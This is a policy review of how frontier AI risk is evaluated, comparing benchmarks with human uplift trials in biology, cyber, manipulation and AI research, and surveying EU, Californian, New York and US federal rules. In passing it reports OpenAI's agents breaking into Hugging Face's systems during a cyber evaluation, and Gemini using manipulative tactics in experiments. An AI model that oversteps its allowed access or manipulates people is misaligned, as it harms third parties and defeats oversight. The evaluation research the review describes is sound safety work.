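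The agents' scores may understate their judgement, because the criteria depended on what the laboratory had decided, and another choice might have been just as sensible. Reilly and colleagues also found that one-sentence hints could draw out the knowledge an agent needed. An expert might know which hint to give, but a novice probably would not.

On the current evidence, SecureBio is probably right that novices can learn basic skills faster than many people assume, and those who think the barrier holds are right that judgement remains scarce. SecureBio's argument deserves some extra scrutiny because it also developed VCT and co-wrote the reanalysis, so much of the case against the barrier comes from one group, although the cell culture result does not.

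The answer also affects which precautions are worth taking. In another passage Turner quotes, Rodriguez and colleagues write that if tacit knowledge is insurmountable, biosecurity work should focus more on insiders and on AI agents misusing laboratories that run experiments for customers. Either could get around the skill barrier without training a novice.

### What a benchmark can stand in for

A benchmark can be a good proxy for how well people do a single step with a model's help if it tests the advice they will need. Mid-2025 models often failed to choose the right materials for DNA assembly. A benchmark that used real beginners' questions about that choice could have revealed the problem before anyone entered a laboratory.

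Active Site chose its models partly because they did well on benchmarks about virology, laboratory protocols and DNA assembly. A test on the right subject can therefore still fail to reveal important mistakes. The wording of the questions, the information supplied with them and the form of the answer also have to resemble real use.

Some newer tests are closer to real laboratory work. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, introduced 100 tasks that use raw experimental data. The company says older benchmarks often use charts and images selected for scientific papers, which may be clearer than what scientists see day to day. Brent and McKelvey want benchmarks that cover each element a person needs to succeed. Either change would make a benchmark more relevant but would not show how much a high-scoring model helps a novice.

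For now, a high score on a general biology benchmark is a good reason to investigate a model or add safeguards, but a company should not describe the score as a measurement of uplift.

### Data that would connect scores to uplift

A formula for predicting uplift, like the one Vaccaro and colleagues proposed, needs benchmark scores and trial results for the same models. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) sets out some of the few pairs available, using Anthropic's trials with experts who wrote virology protocols:

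| Model | VCT score | Uplift in the expert trial |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | About 35% | 1.82 times |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | About 38% | 1.97 times |

It is tempting to draw a line through these points. Uplift rose by 0.15 as the score rose by 3 points, or by 0.05 per point. On that basis, a model scoring 58% would have an uplift of about 3 times:

1.97 + 0.05 × (58 − 38) = 2.97

But a straight line fits any two points perfectly, and a difference of 3 points on VCT may be little more than noise. The next model in the series, Claude Opus 4.6, did not fit the pattern. Anthropic judged it slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5, and it made more critical errors. Even a reliable line would apply only to experts writing plans, not to novices in a laboratory.

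Very small trials do not help much either. Reflection AI had 20 people plan a virus reconstruction with either its own Beam model or Kimi K3. The average scores were 0.4 for Beam and 6.6 for Kimi K3, but the difference was not statistically significant, and one participant's unusual result strongly affected it. The company concluded that neither model gave novices material uplift. If a benchmark ranked Beam above Kimi K3, a trial this small could not show whether the benchmark or the trial was wrong.

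Testing several models, each kept fixed, on the same tasks would give better data. The models should include some weak ones, because a narrow range of high scores makes any relationship between scores and what people can do hard to see. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* recommends reporting uplift separately for people with different levels of expertise. It also recommends measuring five abilities separately: finding information, planning experiments, troubleshooting, doing the physical work and recovering from failure.

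Researchers could find out which part of the process a benchmark predicts by recording, at each step, whether the model's advice was right, whether the person followed it and whether the work succeeded. A benchmark might predict very well whether the advice is right but hardly at all whether the work succeeds. Researchers could also give the models both the novices' questions and an expert's version of them, and measure how much the expert's version improves the answers.

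Repeating Active Site's tasks would be especially useful because the first trial measured how well novices do with only the internet. METR considers this baseline one of the trial's main benefits, since specialists had disagreed widely about it. If a later trial found an uplift of, say, 15 percentage points, researchers could compare it with that baseline.

The DNA assembly results give a rough prediction for such a trial. Suppose 60 of 77 AI users again request materials, newer models give all 60 a workable plan, and 41% of the 60 succeed at the physical work. About 25 people, or 32% of the group, would complete the task, compared with 16% of AI users and 18% of the internet group in 2025. If the success rate in a new trial were close to 16% even though nearly everyone had a workable plan, hands-on skill would be a bigger obstacle than the reanalysis suggests.

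## Does the balance differ for cyberattack, manipulation and automated AI research?

The right mix of evidence depends on what a person has to do for the harm to happen. An AI agent can carry out much of a cyberattack by itself, so an automated test can closely resemble a real attack. Manipulation succeeds only if someone's beliefs or behaviour change, so it is hard to measure without volunteers. People still direct AI research, so human trials are relevant there too, but researchers are struggling to find participants who will work without AI.

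### Why OpenAI placed Astra at its Critical level

A model can meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity by finding and exploiting unknown flaws without human help, or by devising and carrying out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets on its own, given only a goal.

According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a few days of internal tests and some expert assessments led the company to decide on August 6 that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. It paused any work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. On September 1, OpenAI announced that Astra did meet the threshold, the first of its models to do so.

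The evidence combined automated benchmarks with expert-led assessments. Astra scored 100% on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a private version from 20 serious, more recently published flaws. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this version too, and also discovered two previously unknown flaws. In the expert-led assessments, it found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks.

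OpenAI's announcement did not mention a human uplift trial, and a trial would have added little. A model that breaks into a real browser has already done part of what the threshold describes, so nobody has to argue that the test resembles the real task. OpenAI mainly still had to judge whether the model could succeed against enough systems, since the threshold requires "many" and the published examples cover only a few.

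Such realistic tests can be dangerous themselves. During a cyber evaluation, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. Developers have to isolate these tests carefully because a working attack on real software is dangerous wherever that software runs, whereas a wet-lab study can use a harmless substitute for a virus.

### Cyber trials with people

*CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024) describes an early cyber uplift study by Meta. The 62 volunteers were Meta employees, half of them experts in offensive security. Each spent an hour on hacking challenges with a search engine, then an hour on different challenges with Meta's Llama 3 405B model as well. Because everyone used the model second, the benefit of an hour's practice could be mistaken for help from the model, and tiredness could hide any real help.

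RAND's trial of 157 people avoided this problem by assigning participants at random, and found mostly insignificant uplift. Four weeks after RAND published that result, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reported that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, solved each of the same challenges in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. People in the trial had eight hours, and almost none solved the harder challenges, even with the chatbots of 2025. The researchers gave the agent simple prompts that contained no real hacking knowledge and intervened only when a process got stuck.

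The agent's results are slightly less reliable than they appear, because one model used progress that a different model had already made on a target. The retest also used newer models and replaced a chatbot with an agent, so it cannot show how much each change contributed. This hardly matters for a safety decision, because an attacker would have both the newer models and the agent.

RAND's human trial was still useful because it provided a result from people to compare with the agent's success. How hard a task is for people without AI changes slowly, so a trial's results for that group stay useful long after its estimate of uplift is out of date.

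Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code can now carry out these attacks. They are probably right, but researchers installed the agent and typed the prompts. A small trial could test whether beginners can start the agent and notice when it gets stuck. This trial would be much cheaper than the original because each attempt would take about an hour.

A hacking competition provides weaker evidence about people working with agents. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that about 73% of 120 teams with AI agents solved at least one challenge, compared with 46% of 958 human-only teams. The difference was largest among lower-ranked teams, which fits RAND's larger estimates for novices. But teams were not randomly assigned to use AI, so those that entered with agents may have been more skilled or committed to begin with.

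Automated tests also suit cybersecurity because the models are improving so fast. UK AISI measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete reliably, judged by how long the task takes a human expert. In February 2026, the institute estimated that the time horizon at 80% reliability was doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. About nine months passed between the start of RAND's trial and its publication. At that rate, the time horizon would have grown almost fourfold:

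2^(9 ÷ 4.7) ≈ 3.8

Newer models had beaten even that projection by May.

Most of these tests use passive targets with no defenders, while a real company might notice an attack and respond, perhaps with the help of its own AI. Sperisen and colleagues want future tests to include active defenders, although these tests would cost much more and their results would depend on how good the defenders were. This would bring people back into cyber testing as the model's opponents instead of its users.

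### Manipulation experiments

A benchmark can measure how often a model tries to manipulate someone, but not whether it succeeds. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. The researchers worked at Google DeepMind and tested the company's Gemini 3 Pro. They define manipulation as influence that, unlike persuasion with facts and evidence, bypasses a person's ability to reason, for example through false urgency.

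Participants rated their view of a public policy, an investment or a health supplement from 0 to 100. About a third then read cards that favored one side, while the others discussed the topic with Gemini for at least five exchanges. In half of these conversations, Gemini had instructions to use manipulative tactics. In the other half, it had a hidden goal but no instruction to manipulate, and it was told not to deceive.

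Everyone then gave their view again and decided whether to act on it, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus payment. The researchers had invented the charities, funds and supplements, and debriefed participants.

In the conversations about policy, Gemini used manipulative tactics in 30.3% of its replies when instructed to and in 8.8% otherwise. Yet both versions did better than the cards on three of the four measures of their effect on people, with no significant difference between them. A benchmark that counted manipulative replies would have rated the instructed version more than three times as dangerous as the other.

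Some tactics may have backfired. People were less likely to move towards Gemini's position in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so where it attacked other groups. These are only correlations, and Gemini might have used these appeals when people were already resisting. The researchers also did not correct for multiple comparisons.

Simulated people can't easily replace volunteers either. Gemini used manipulative tactics more often in the researchers' artificial conversations than with real participants.

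The results also varied by topic and country. Gemini had the most influence on investment decisions and the least on health decisions. On health, the version without instructions to manipulate was less likely than the cards to strengthen a person's existing view. In 22 of 24 comparisons, people in India responded significantly differently from people in Britain or the United States. A company that tests one topic in one country therefore cannot assume that the result applies to other topics or countries.

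The choice of baseline makes the size of the danger hard to judge. A conversation may hold people's attention better than a few cards, even if the model argues honestly, and the outcome measures count rational persuasion as well as manipulation. The health cards were also unusually persuasive, which would have made Gemini look weaker on that topic. Comparing a new model with a human persuader or an older model would be more useful for deciding whether it had crossed a threshold.

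Sample size is less of a problem. The nine experiments averaged about 1,120 people each, or roughly 370 per group. By the sample-size formula used for Active Site's trial, that gives an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 39%, though each belief measure covered only some of the participants. Akbulut and colleagues recruited people online for a short task, so the usual objection that human trials are too slow and expensive is much weaker for manipulation.

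Google DeepMind included the first results in its November 2025 Frontier Safety Framework report on Gemini 3 Pro. The later paper adds counts of manipulative tactics and more detail on each topic and country. Akbulut and colleagues do not propose how large a change in belief should put a model over a threshold. That would be hard to set from these experiments because researchers cannot ethically cause real harm, and persuading someone to risk a one-dollar bonus is very different from persuading them to risk their savings.

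### METR's trials with software developers

In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial to find out how much AI sped up experienced programmers. Sixteen developers listed 246 tasks from open-source projects they already worked on, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Randomising tasks instead of people let METR compare each developer's work with and without AI.

The tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers believed that AI had made them faster, and overestimated its benefit by about 40 percentage points. The group was small and knew the code well, and the tools are now out of date. But the trial is still a strong reason to be wary of people's estimates of their own productivity.

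METR began a larger trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks (METR, 2026). AI reduced the time per task by 18% for the ten developers from the first trial (interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase) and by 4% for the 47 new developers (interval from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase). Both intervals include zero, so AI may have had no effect on either group's time.

METR considers the new data unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed held back some tasks that they did not want to do without AI, and one participant finished none of the tasks on which METR had forbidden it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to accept the restriction.

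For example, suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take four hours without AI, and AI cuts five of them to one hour but doesn't help with the others. AI reduces the total from 40 hours to 25, or by 38%. If the developer holds back four of the five tasks that AI helps with from the trial, the measured reduction is from 24 hours to 21, or only 13%.

Measuring time also became harder. Some developers worked on something else while an agent ran, so it was unclear how many hours to count for each task. Others produced work of a different quality with AI, or chose different kinds of task.

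METR is considering several other designs. It could pay more for short, intense experiments, or assign each developer to work either entirely with AI or entirely without it. The second option would stop developers from holding back particular tasks, but it would probably discourage more of them from joining, and it would need more participants. Giving everyone the same fixed tasks seems most useful for threshold decisions, because an agent could also attempt those tasks alone, providing a third comparison. However, the tasks would be less like a developer's real work.

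### Internal measures of research speed

To assess automated AI research, companies increasingly track their own researchers instead of running trials. Anthropic has a particular reason to do so, because one way AI can cross its threshold for automated research is by helping to double the rate of progress. OpenAI presents its figures mainly as a way to inform the public, though it also used internal measurements to conclude that it had built an "automated research intern".

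The measures below come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) and from press accounts by EconoTimes (*OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task*, 2026), The Next Web (*Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*) and the website vibecodehq.

| Company and measure | Result | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: agents' working time | 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday in August 2026 | Does not measure useful output |
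| OpenAI: two-to-four-hour tasks that agents completed without help | 46% in October, up from 23% in March | OpenAI estimates how long a person would take |
| Anthropic: Claude's choice of the next research step, compared with a person's | 64% in April, up from 51% in November 2025 | Covers only difficult moments in a project |
| Anthropic: poll of 130 staff | Median of about four times the output in March | Relies on people's own estimates |

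These figures are more recent than those from any trial, and they cover real work inside the companies. The direction is fairly clear, but none of the figures includes a comparison group doing the same work without AI, so they do not measure uplift. OpenAI notes, for example, that its researchers are running more experiments than before but also have much more computing power.

People still matter to the results. Over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully between about February and July involved at least one human intervention. In Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 coding sessions, people made most decisions about what to do and Claude made most decisions about how to do it. Users with more expertise got more work out of Claude per instruction.

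Staff polls can also mislead if they measure speed instead of value. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but estimated only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the question's wording. People use AI for things they would not otherwise have done, such as building an attractive dashboard for their data, so a large gain in speed can produce a smaller gain in value.

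METR's own employees, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR also looked at seven people who reported at least tenfold gains in value on two or more questions. It could examine the public work of two of them, and concluded that both were exaggerating. The survey is far from representative, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied.

Even a perfect measurement of coding speed would not show whether research progress had doubled. If AI speeds up a share s of the work by a factor of k and leaves the rest unchanged, then:

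overall speed-up = 1 ÷ [(1 − s) + s ÷ k]

If coding takes half of a researcher's time and AI makes it eight times as fast, the overall speed-up is 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 8), or about 1.8 times, which is below Anthropic's threshold. Even if coding took no time, research would only double in speed. OpenAI similarly expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to become the bottleneck.

A human trial could check the estimates for particular tasks. The developers in METR's 2025 trial were wrong even about whether AI was speeding them up, and a company might not notice a similar mistake without a comparison group. But a trial could hardly measure the pace of a whole company, because the company would have to deny AI to some of its research teams for months. The best approach is probably to track how much of the research is done by AI agents alone and use small trials to check what staff report about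 the rest.

### When a human trial adds information

A reasonable rule is to test the model alone first, then add a human trial if the automated test leaves out something a person still has to do, judge or undergo, and if the trial's result could change a decision.

If an agent reliably completes the whole dangerous task and anyone can start it, low scores in a human trial are not evidence that the model is safer, because a sensible attacker would let the agent do the work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, novices using a model often scored lower than the model did alone, so a company that looked only at the novices' scores would have underestimated the danger.

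If the agent fails an automated test, the company has not yet ruled out the danger, because a person working with the agent might supply the missing step. A human trial is most useful in this case. Testing for manipulation always requires a human trial, because the harm the company is trying to measure is the person's reaction.

In biology, the balance currently favors human trials. No automated test covered everything that novices had to do in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues. Robots could take over part of that laboratory work.

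The trial's DNA assembly task gives a rough idea of the effect. Among the AI users who requested materials, 48% had a workable plan, and 41% of those succeeded at the physical work:

0.48 × 0.41 ≈ 20%

If a robot did the physical work with an 80% success rate, the total would rise to about 39%. If better models also gave 90% of people a workable plan, it would reach 72%, although the novices would have learned no laboratory skills. At that point, testing the model and the robot together would be more informative than another eight-week laboratory trial with novices.

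The 80% figure is an assumption, and the three successful robot runs by Liu and colleagues provide little evidence for it. Someone also has to own or hire a robot, supply the materials and load them. Human trials could then concentrate on those steps. If the robot belongs to a commercial laboratory, evaluators could use harmless orders to test whether its staff notice suspicious requests. The people tested would be those trying to stop an attack, like active defenders in cybersecurity.

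Biological design tools matter most for the thresholds on new types of weapon, where the main uncertainty is whether a design would work at all. Unlike a trial with novices, laboratory tests of harmless designs can address that uncertainty, and they do not need a control group of people without AI. Comparing expert teams with and without the model is useful only while experts still have to guide the tools or choose between the designs.

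For now, human trials probably deserve more weight than automated tests, since even the best agents rarely choose the right next experiment. Switching to mainly automated tests would make sense once an agent with a robot can complete a harmless project, from planning to final product, more often than novices who have the same model.

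## What do existing laws and codes require?

The European Union's AI Act and the frontier AI laws of California and New York do not require developers to run human uplift trials. The EU comes closest. A code of practice under the Act lists human uplift studies as one possible method and sets a standard of rigour for companies' pre-release tests. The state laws mainly require companies to publish their own frameworks and follow them. A September 2026 accord between the White House and six companies is voluntary and deals mostly with audits.

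### The EU's AI Act and its Code of Practice

The AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which are roughly the most capable models on the EU market. These developers must evaluate their models with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, which is close to red-teaming. The Act does not mention human uplift trials.

The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains in much more detail how a developer can meet these duties. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part on systemic risk, with a statement from the independent experts who led the drafting. The experts assumed this part would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

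Signing the Code is voluntary, and Meta, for example, declined to sign in 2025. According to the law firm AKD's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signatories can demonstrate compliance with less paperwork and more legal certainty. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that a company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act, but can show compliance by other means.

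### Human uplift studies are only an example

Signatories to the Code must run "at least state-of-the-art" evaluations for each systemic risk they identify. Its examples of suitable methods include question sets, benchmarks, red-teaming, human uplift studies and simulations. The only kind of testing it requires is some open-ended exploration of the model to look for unexpected behaviour and the limits of its abilities. A company could do this through red-teaming, without recruiting volunteers.

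How much evidence a company needs depends on the situation:

| Situation | What the Code asks for |
|---|---|
| Checkpoints during development and after release | Lighter tests, which may be automated and need not meet the full standard of rigour |
| Before release, and after important changes | A full risk assessment with rigorous evaluations, normally including some by outside evaluators |
| A model no riskier than one already assessed | Light benchmarks to support the comparison; no outside evaluators needed |

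The rule in the last row relies heavily on automated benchmarks. A company may treat a new model as "similarly safe" if it scores no higher than an older, accepted model on benchmarks of general and risk-specific ability. The company must also foresee no new way for the model to cause harm and have no other reason to think the risk has grown. This sensibly avoids repeating work, but equal scores on a saturated benchmark are poor evidence that two models are equally dangerous.

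The Code also lets companies ignore small gains in ability that do not materially increase the risk. Once a similarly safe model has been through the process, it can apparently serve as the reference for the next one, so small gains could add up. Anthropic's comparison between Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 has the same weakness.

### The standard of rigour

Evaluations in a full assessment need internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means the result is accurate for the test itself. The Code suggests showing this with large enough samples, measures of statistical power, controls for confounding factors and blinded graders. These suggestions fit human trials well. The Code sets no minimum sample size, but the standard would be hard to meet with a study of eight people.

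External validity means that a test's result is a good guide to what happens outside it. This should favour human trials over benchmarks when the danger depends on what a novice can do. However, the Code defines external validity in terms of the model's behaviour in the real world and does not mention whether its users succeed. A benchmark could predict well how a model will answer novices without showing whether the answers help them.

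The Code defines reproducibility as getting consistent results from the same data, code and conditions, which is much easier with automated benchmarks than with human trials. A developer can still meet the standard with a human trial by having it peer reviewed or by giving the EU's AI Office the trial's methods and data.

The time the Code suggests for testing is also short for a large trial. Its example of an appropriate period for most risks and methods is at least 20 business days, while Active Site's participants spent about 40 business days in the laboratory. Because the Code's figure is an example, a company could take longer.

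### Could "state of the art" mean a human trial?

In practice, the Code arguably sometimes requires human evidence. It describes biological and chemical risk partly as "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors", which is a claim about people. It also calls for companies to use state-of-the-art methods in many cases, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. A high benchmark score cannot rule it out, so a company might need human evidence.

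But the Code also requires companies to keep their assessments proportionate to the risk, and they have to justify their conclusion that the remaining risk is acceptable. A company can assume that its model would help novices and argue that its safeguards prevent this. It then has to test the safeguards, including against people trying to get around them, but does not have to measure the uplift from the unprotected model.

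The Code therefore probably does not require a human trial of a model with strong safeguards. A company would have a weaker case for skipping a trial if it released a high-scoring model with few safeguards because it believed novices could not use the model's advice, since that belief is hard to support with benchmarks alone.

The Code also requires companies to set measurable risk tiers and leave a safety margin below them, but it does not specify how large the margin should be. If a company set a tier at an uplift of 10 percentage points, Active Site's result, with an interval of −10 to +7, would leave 3 points between the top of the interval and the tier. The company would have to explain why 3 points was enough to allow for better prompting, later improvements to the model and differences between the trial and a real attack.

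### What the AI Office can demand

A signatory must give the AI Office a report on each new model by the time it releases the model, but it does not need the Office's approval to release it. The report cannot contain redactions unless national security law requires them. If the Office believes the signatory is acting in good faith, the signatory can submit the full report up to 15 business days late, as long as it provides an interim version.

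The report must contain every evaluation result relevant to understanding the risk, so a company should not leave out a trial because the result was unwelcome. It must also explain how the company ran and scored each evaluation, how it drew out the model's abilities and, where applicable, how the scores compare with human ones. For each relevant evaluation, the company must include at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs, and the Office can ask for more. In a human trial, the samples could presumably be participants' conversations with the model.

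These requirements cover many of the details that companies leave out of their public reports. The public may still not see those details, because companies only have to publish a summary, and only if this is necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

New research can also oblige a company to update its report. One of the Code's examples is a development that materially undermines the external validity of earlier evaluations. If an independent trial found that novices did far better with a model than expected from its benchmark scores, the company would probably have to reconsider its assessment. Companies must update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. METR has proposed the same interval for large human trials.

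The Commission, which runs the AI Office, gained its enforcement powers over these rules on August 2, 2026. It can request information, demand access to a model and order a recall. Hill (2025) reported in *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that these powers would apply to models already on the market a year later than to new ones. Under the Act, the Commission can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

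The Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, for instance when a company hasn't provided enough information. The Act doesn't limit these evaluations to automated tests, so they could presumably include a human trial, though the results might come too late to affect that model.

The Code may help human trials more by making them easier for outsiders to run. After releasing a model, signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to its most capable version and to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe. Signatories cannot retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally cannot delay publication by more than 30 business days. Access to the version with the fewest safeguards would help researchers avoid refusals, but it does not guarantee that the model will stay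 the same throughout a trial.

### California and New York rely on companies' own frameworks

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, including how they set capability thresholds and whether they use outside evaluators. They must also summarise the results of their risk assessments when they release a new model. The law does not prescribe any type of test. Anthropic supported the law and praised the flexibility it leaves developers in implementing their safety measures.

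SB 53 requires a large developer to follow the framework it publishes, and the state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation. If a company promised in its framework to run a human trial before each release, it could face a penalty for skipping one. This makes the promise more credible, but it also gives companies a reason not to make it, since a framework that mentions only "evaluations" is much easier to follow.

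New York's RAISE Act also relies on developers' own published frameworks and does not prescribe human trials. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after she and legislators agreed on changes that brought it closer to California's law. It is due to take effect in January 2027.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic answer to these laws

OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework for SB 53 and the EU Code. As in the voluntary Preparedness Framework, automated tests come first, and OpenAI treats red-teaming, consultations and outside evaluations as "additional evidence". The two frameworks differ slightly in that only the voluntary one gives wet-lab studies as an example of an outside evaluation. The legal framework also does not mention controlled comparisons.

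The legal document counts a risk as severe if a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, whereas the voluntary framework's definition starts at thousands of deaths or serious injuries. Yet OpenAI describes the middle tier for biology and chemistry in the same terms as its High threshold, and does not explain whether less uplift would be enough to matter when the harm is smaller.

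OpenAI also gives examples of what a model in this tier can do, such as providing accurate, detailed information similar to an expert's and enabling successful troubleshooting. Testers can judge the first example, the quality of the model's answers, without recruiting novices. That may not be enough, because in Amazon's study good chemical instructions did not lead to materially better plans. OpenAI writes that its tiers measure capabilities against "uplift metrics" but does not publish a figure for how much uplift would put a model in the middle tier.

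The Code and OpenAI's document differ most clearly on manipulation. The Code requires every signatory to assess this risk and set measurable tiers for it. OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory", describes no tiers and argues that monitoring after release may work better than evaluations beforehand. Google DeepMind's experiments show that researchers can measure at least some forms of influence before release, although monitoring can reveal organised campaigns that a laboratory experiment would miss. OpenAI's document is a public summary, and the version it must give the AI Office may contain more.

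OpenAI also does not commit to outside testing. The Code normally requires independent evaluators before release, but the company says only that it "may" seek input from outside experts, including independent evaluators.

Anthropic announced its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, shortly before California's SB 53 took effect, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). The framework covers cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and sabotage or loss of control by AI. The announcement describes a tiered system for evaluating capabilities in these areas but does not name particular tests.

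Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy remains a separate, voluntary document that can go further than the law. OpenAI also keeps its voluntary framework separate from its legal one. Both companies can therefore set ambitious goals in their voluntary frameworks while accepting narrower legal obligations.

### The White House Accord

Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI. President Trump called the two-page document morally binding, but it creates no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

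The companies agreed to monitor their models' capabilities in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. An internal team, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee are each supposed to add a further check. According to the text quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the "controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended".

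An audit of this kind could confirm that a company ran its benchmarks properly without assessing whether benchmarks were the right test. The Accord does not require auditors to consider that question, though a good auditor might well do so.

The original text contained no dates. In December, the companies agreed to the following deadlines, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, took from a White House statement:

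| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

The auditors have no deadline. The minimum standards could cover how companies test for dangerous capabilities, since monitoring capabilities is one of the controls in the Accord. But the companies will set these standards internally, and none of the listed commitments mentions a type of test.

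The choice of auditor may therefore matter more than the Accord's wording. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names METR, SecureBio and Accenture, and METR's team is getting access similar to an employee's. METR and SecureBio have both helped run studies of novices using AI, so they would know how to judge whether a company needed human evidence. METR will publish its risk assessments, so it could publicly criticise a gap in the evidence, though it could not make Anthropic fill it.

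### Federal testing and proposals for new laws

The US government has also chosen benchmarks to measure AI models' hacking abilities. A 2026 executive order told agencies to develop a classified benchmarking process, according to Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026). The process is meant to set the level at which the director of the National Security Agency designates a model as a "covered frontier model". Benchmarks are a reasonable choice for cyberattacks, but this process would be a poor template for rules about biology.

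The White House has not published its wider plans for vetting models. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported in August that only a select group of companies would know the details, so outsiders cannot tell whether the framework includes any studies with people.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that US Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would create a testing programme for advanced AI at the Department of Energy. The bill calls for classified testing, red-teaming and outside assessments. These categories could include a human trial, but the bill as introduced does not specifically require one.

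In June 2026, OpenAI proposed federal testing by an evaluator that could not block a model's release, according to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026). Eight days later, Anthropic proposed a system closer to aviation regulation, in which the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests. The choice of test would matter much more under Anthropic's proposal, because a false alarm from a benchmark could keep a useful model off the market, and waiting for a human trial could delay every release by months.

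## Should regulation require evidence from human subjects?

A law requiring a human uplift trial before every release would probably do more harm than good. Requiring one is easier to justify when a company wants to release a high-scoring model with weak safeguards because it believes the model would not help novices much. Even Vaccaro and colleagues, who want uplift measurement to become routine, would rely on benchmarks between trials.

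### The case for a mandate

Supporters of human evidence cite companies' existing commitments. OpenAI's and Anthropic's weapons thresholds concern what people can do, so Vaccaro and colleagues want companies to run tests with human subjects. They think the usual methods stop too early. Outside raters judge whether an answer is harmful but don't try to use it. Red-teamers usually stop once the model produces something dangerous, so they don't learn whether a person could act on it.

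Benchmarks can also overstate or understate a model's abilities. The scores of mid-2025 models probably overstated how much those models could help novices in a laboratory, while the simulated test in Liu and colleagues' robot experiment understated what a model could do. A company that relies on benchmarks could therefore restrict a fairly harmless model or release a dangerous one.

Without regulation, companies tend to choose automated tests, which are cheaper than human trials. The Future of Life Institute credited only one of seven developers with a human uplift trial in July 2025. A company that pays for a slow trial while its competitors run benchmarks loses time and may get an unwelcome result. A legal requirement would put the same burden on all developers.

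A common legal standard could also make results easier to compare. Gupta and colleagues complain that existing studies define non-experts, baselines and scoring differently. Vaccaro and colleagues listed nine public evaluations of people using AI for harmful tasks and found that only one had released its data.

The argument about cheap tests is weaker for models with good safeguards. Companies have mostly responded to high benchmark scores by adding protections, so a misleadingly high score mainly inconveniences legitimate users. Cheap tests are more dangerous when their results give a company a reason to leave protections out.

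### What Vaccaro and colleagues propose

Vaccaro and colleagues want developers to estimate uplift from benchmark scores and run human studies of the most serious scenarios before release, ideally with a government AI institute. The institutes would keep secure registries of results, combine data from different companies to spot trends, and maintain shared forecasts of uplift. Funders would offer small, fast grants to study any model that shows an unexpected jump in ability.

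Regulators would set levels of uplift at which a review becomes mandatory. The researchers do not call for a full trial of every model. They warn that repeating such trials too often could stall testing and leave policymakers responding to outdated risks.

The proposed rule depends on the amount of uplift, so it works only if someone has already measured or predicted that amount. There is not yet enough trial data to predict it reliably. Until there is, regulators would need some other trigger, most likely a benchmark score.

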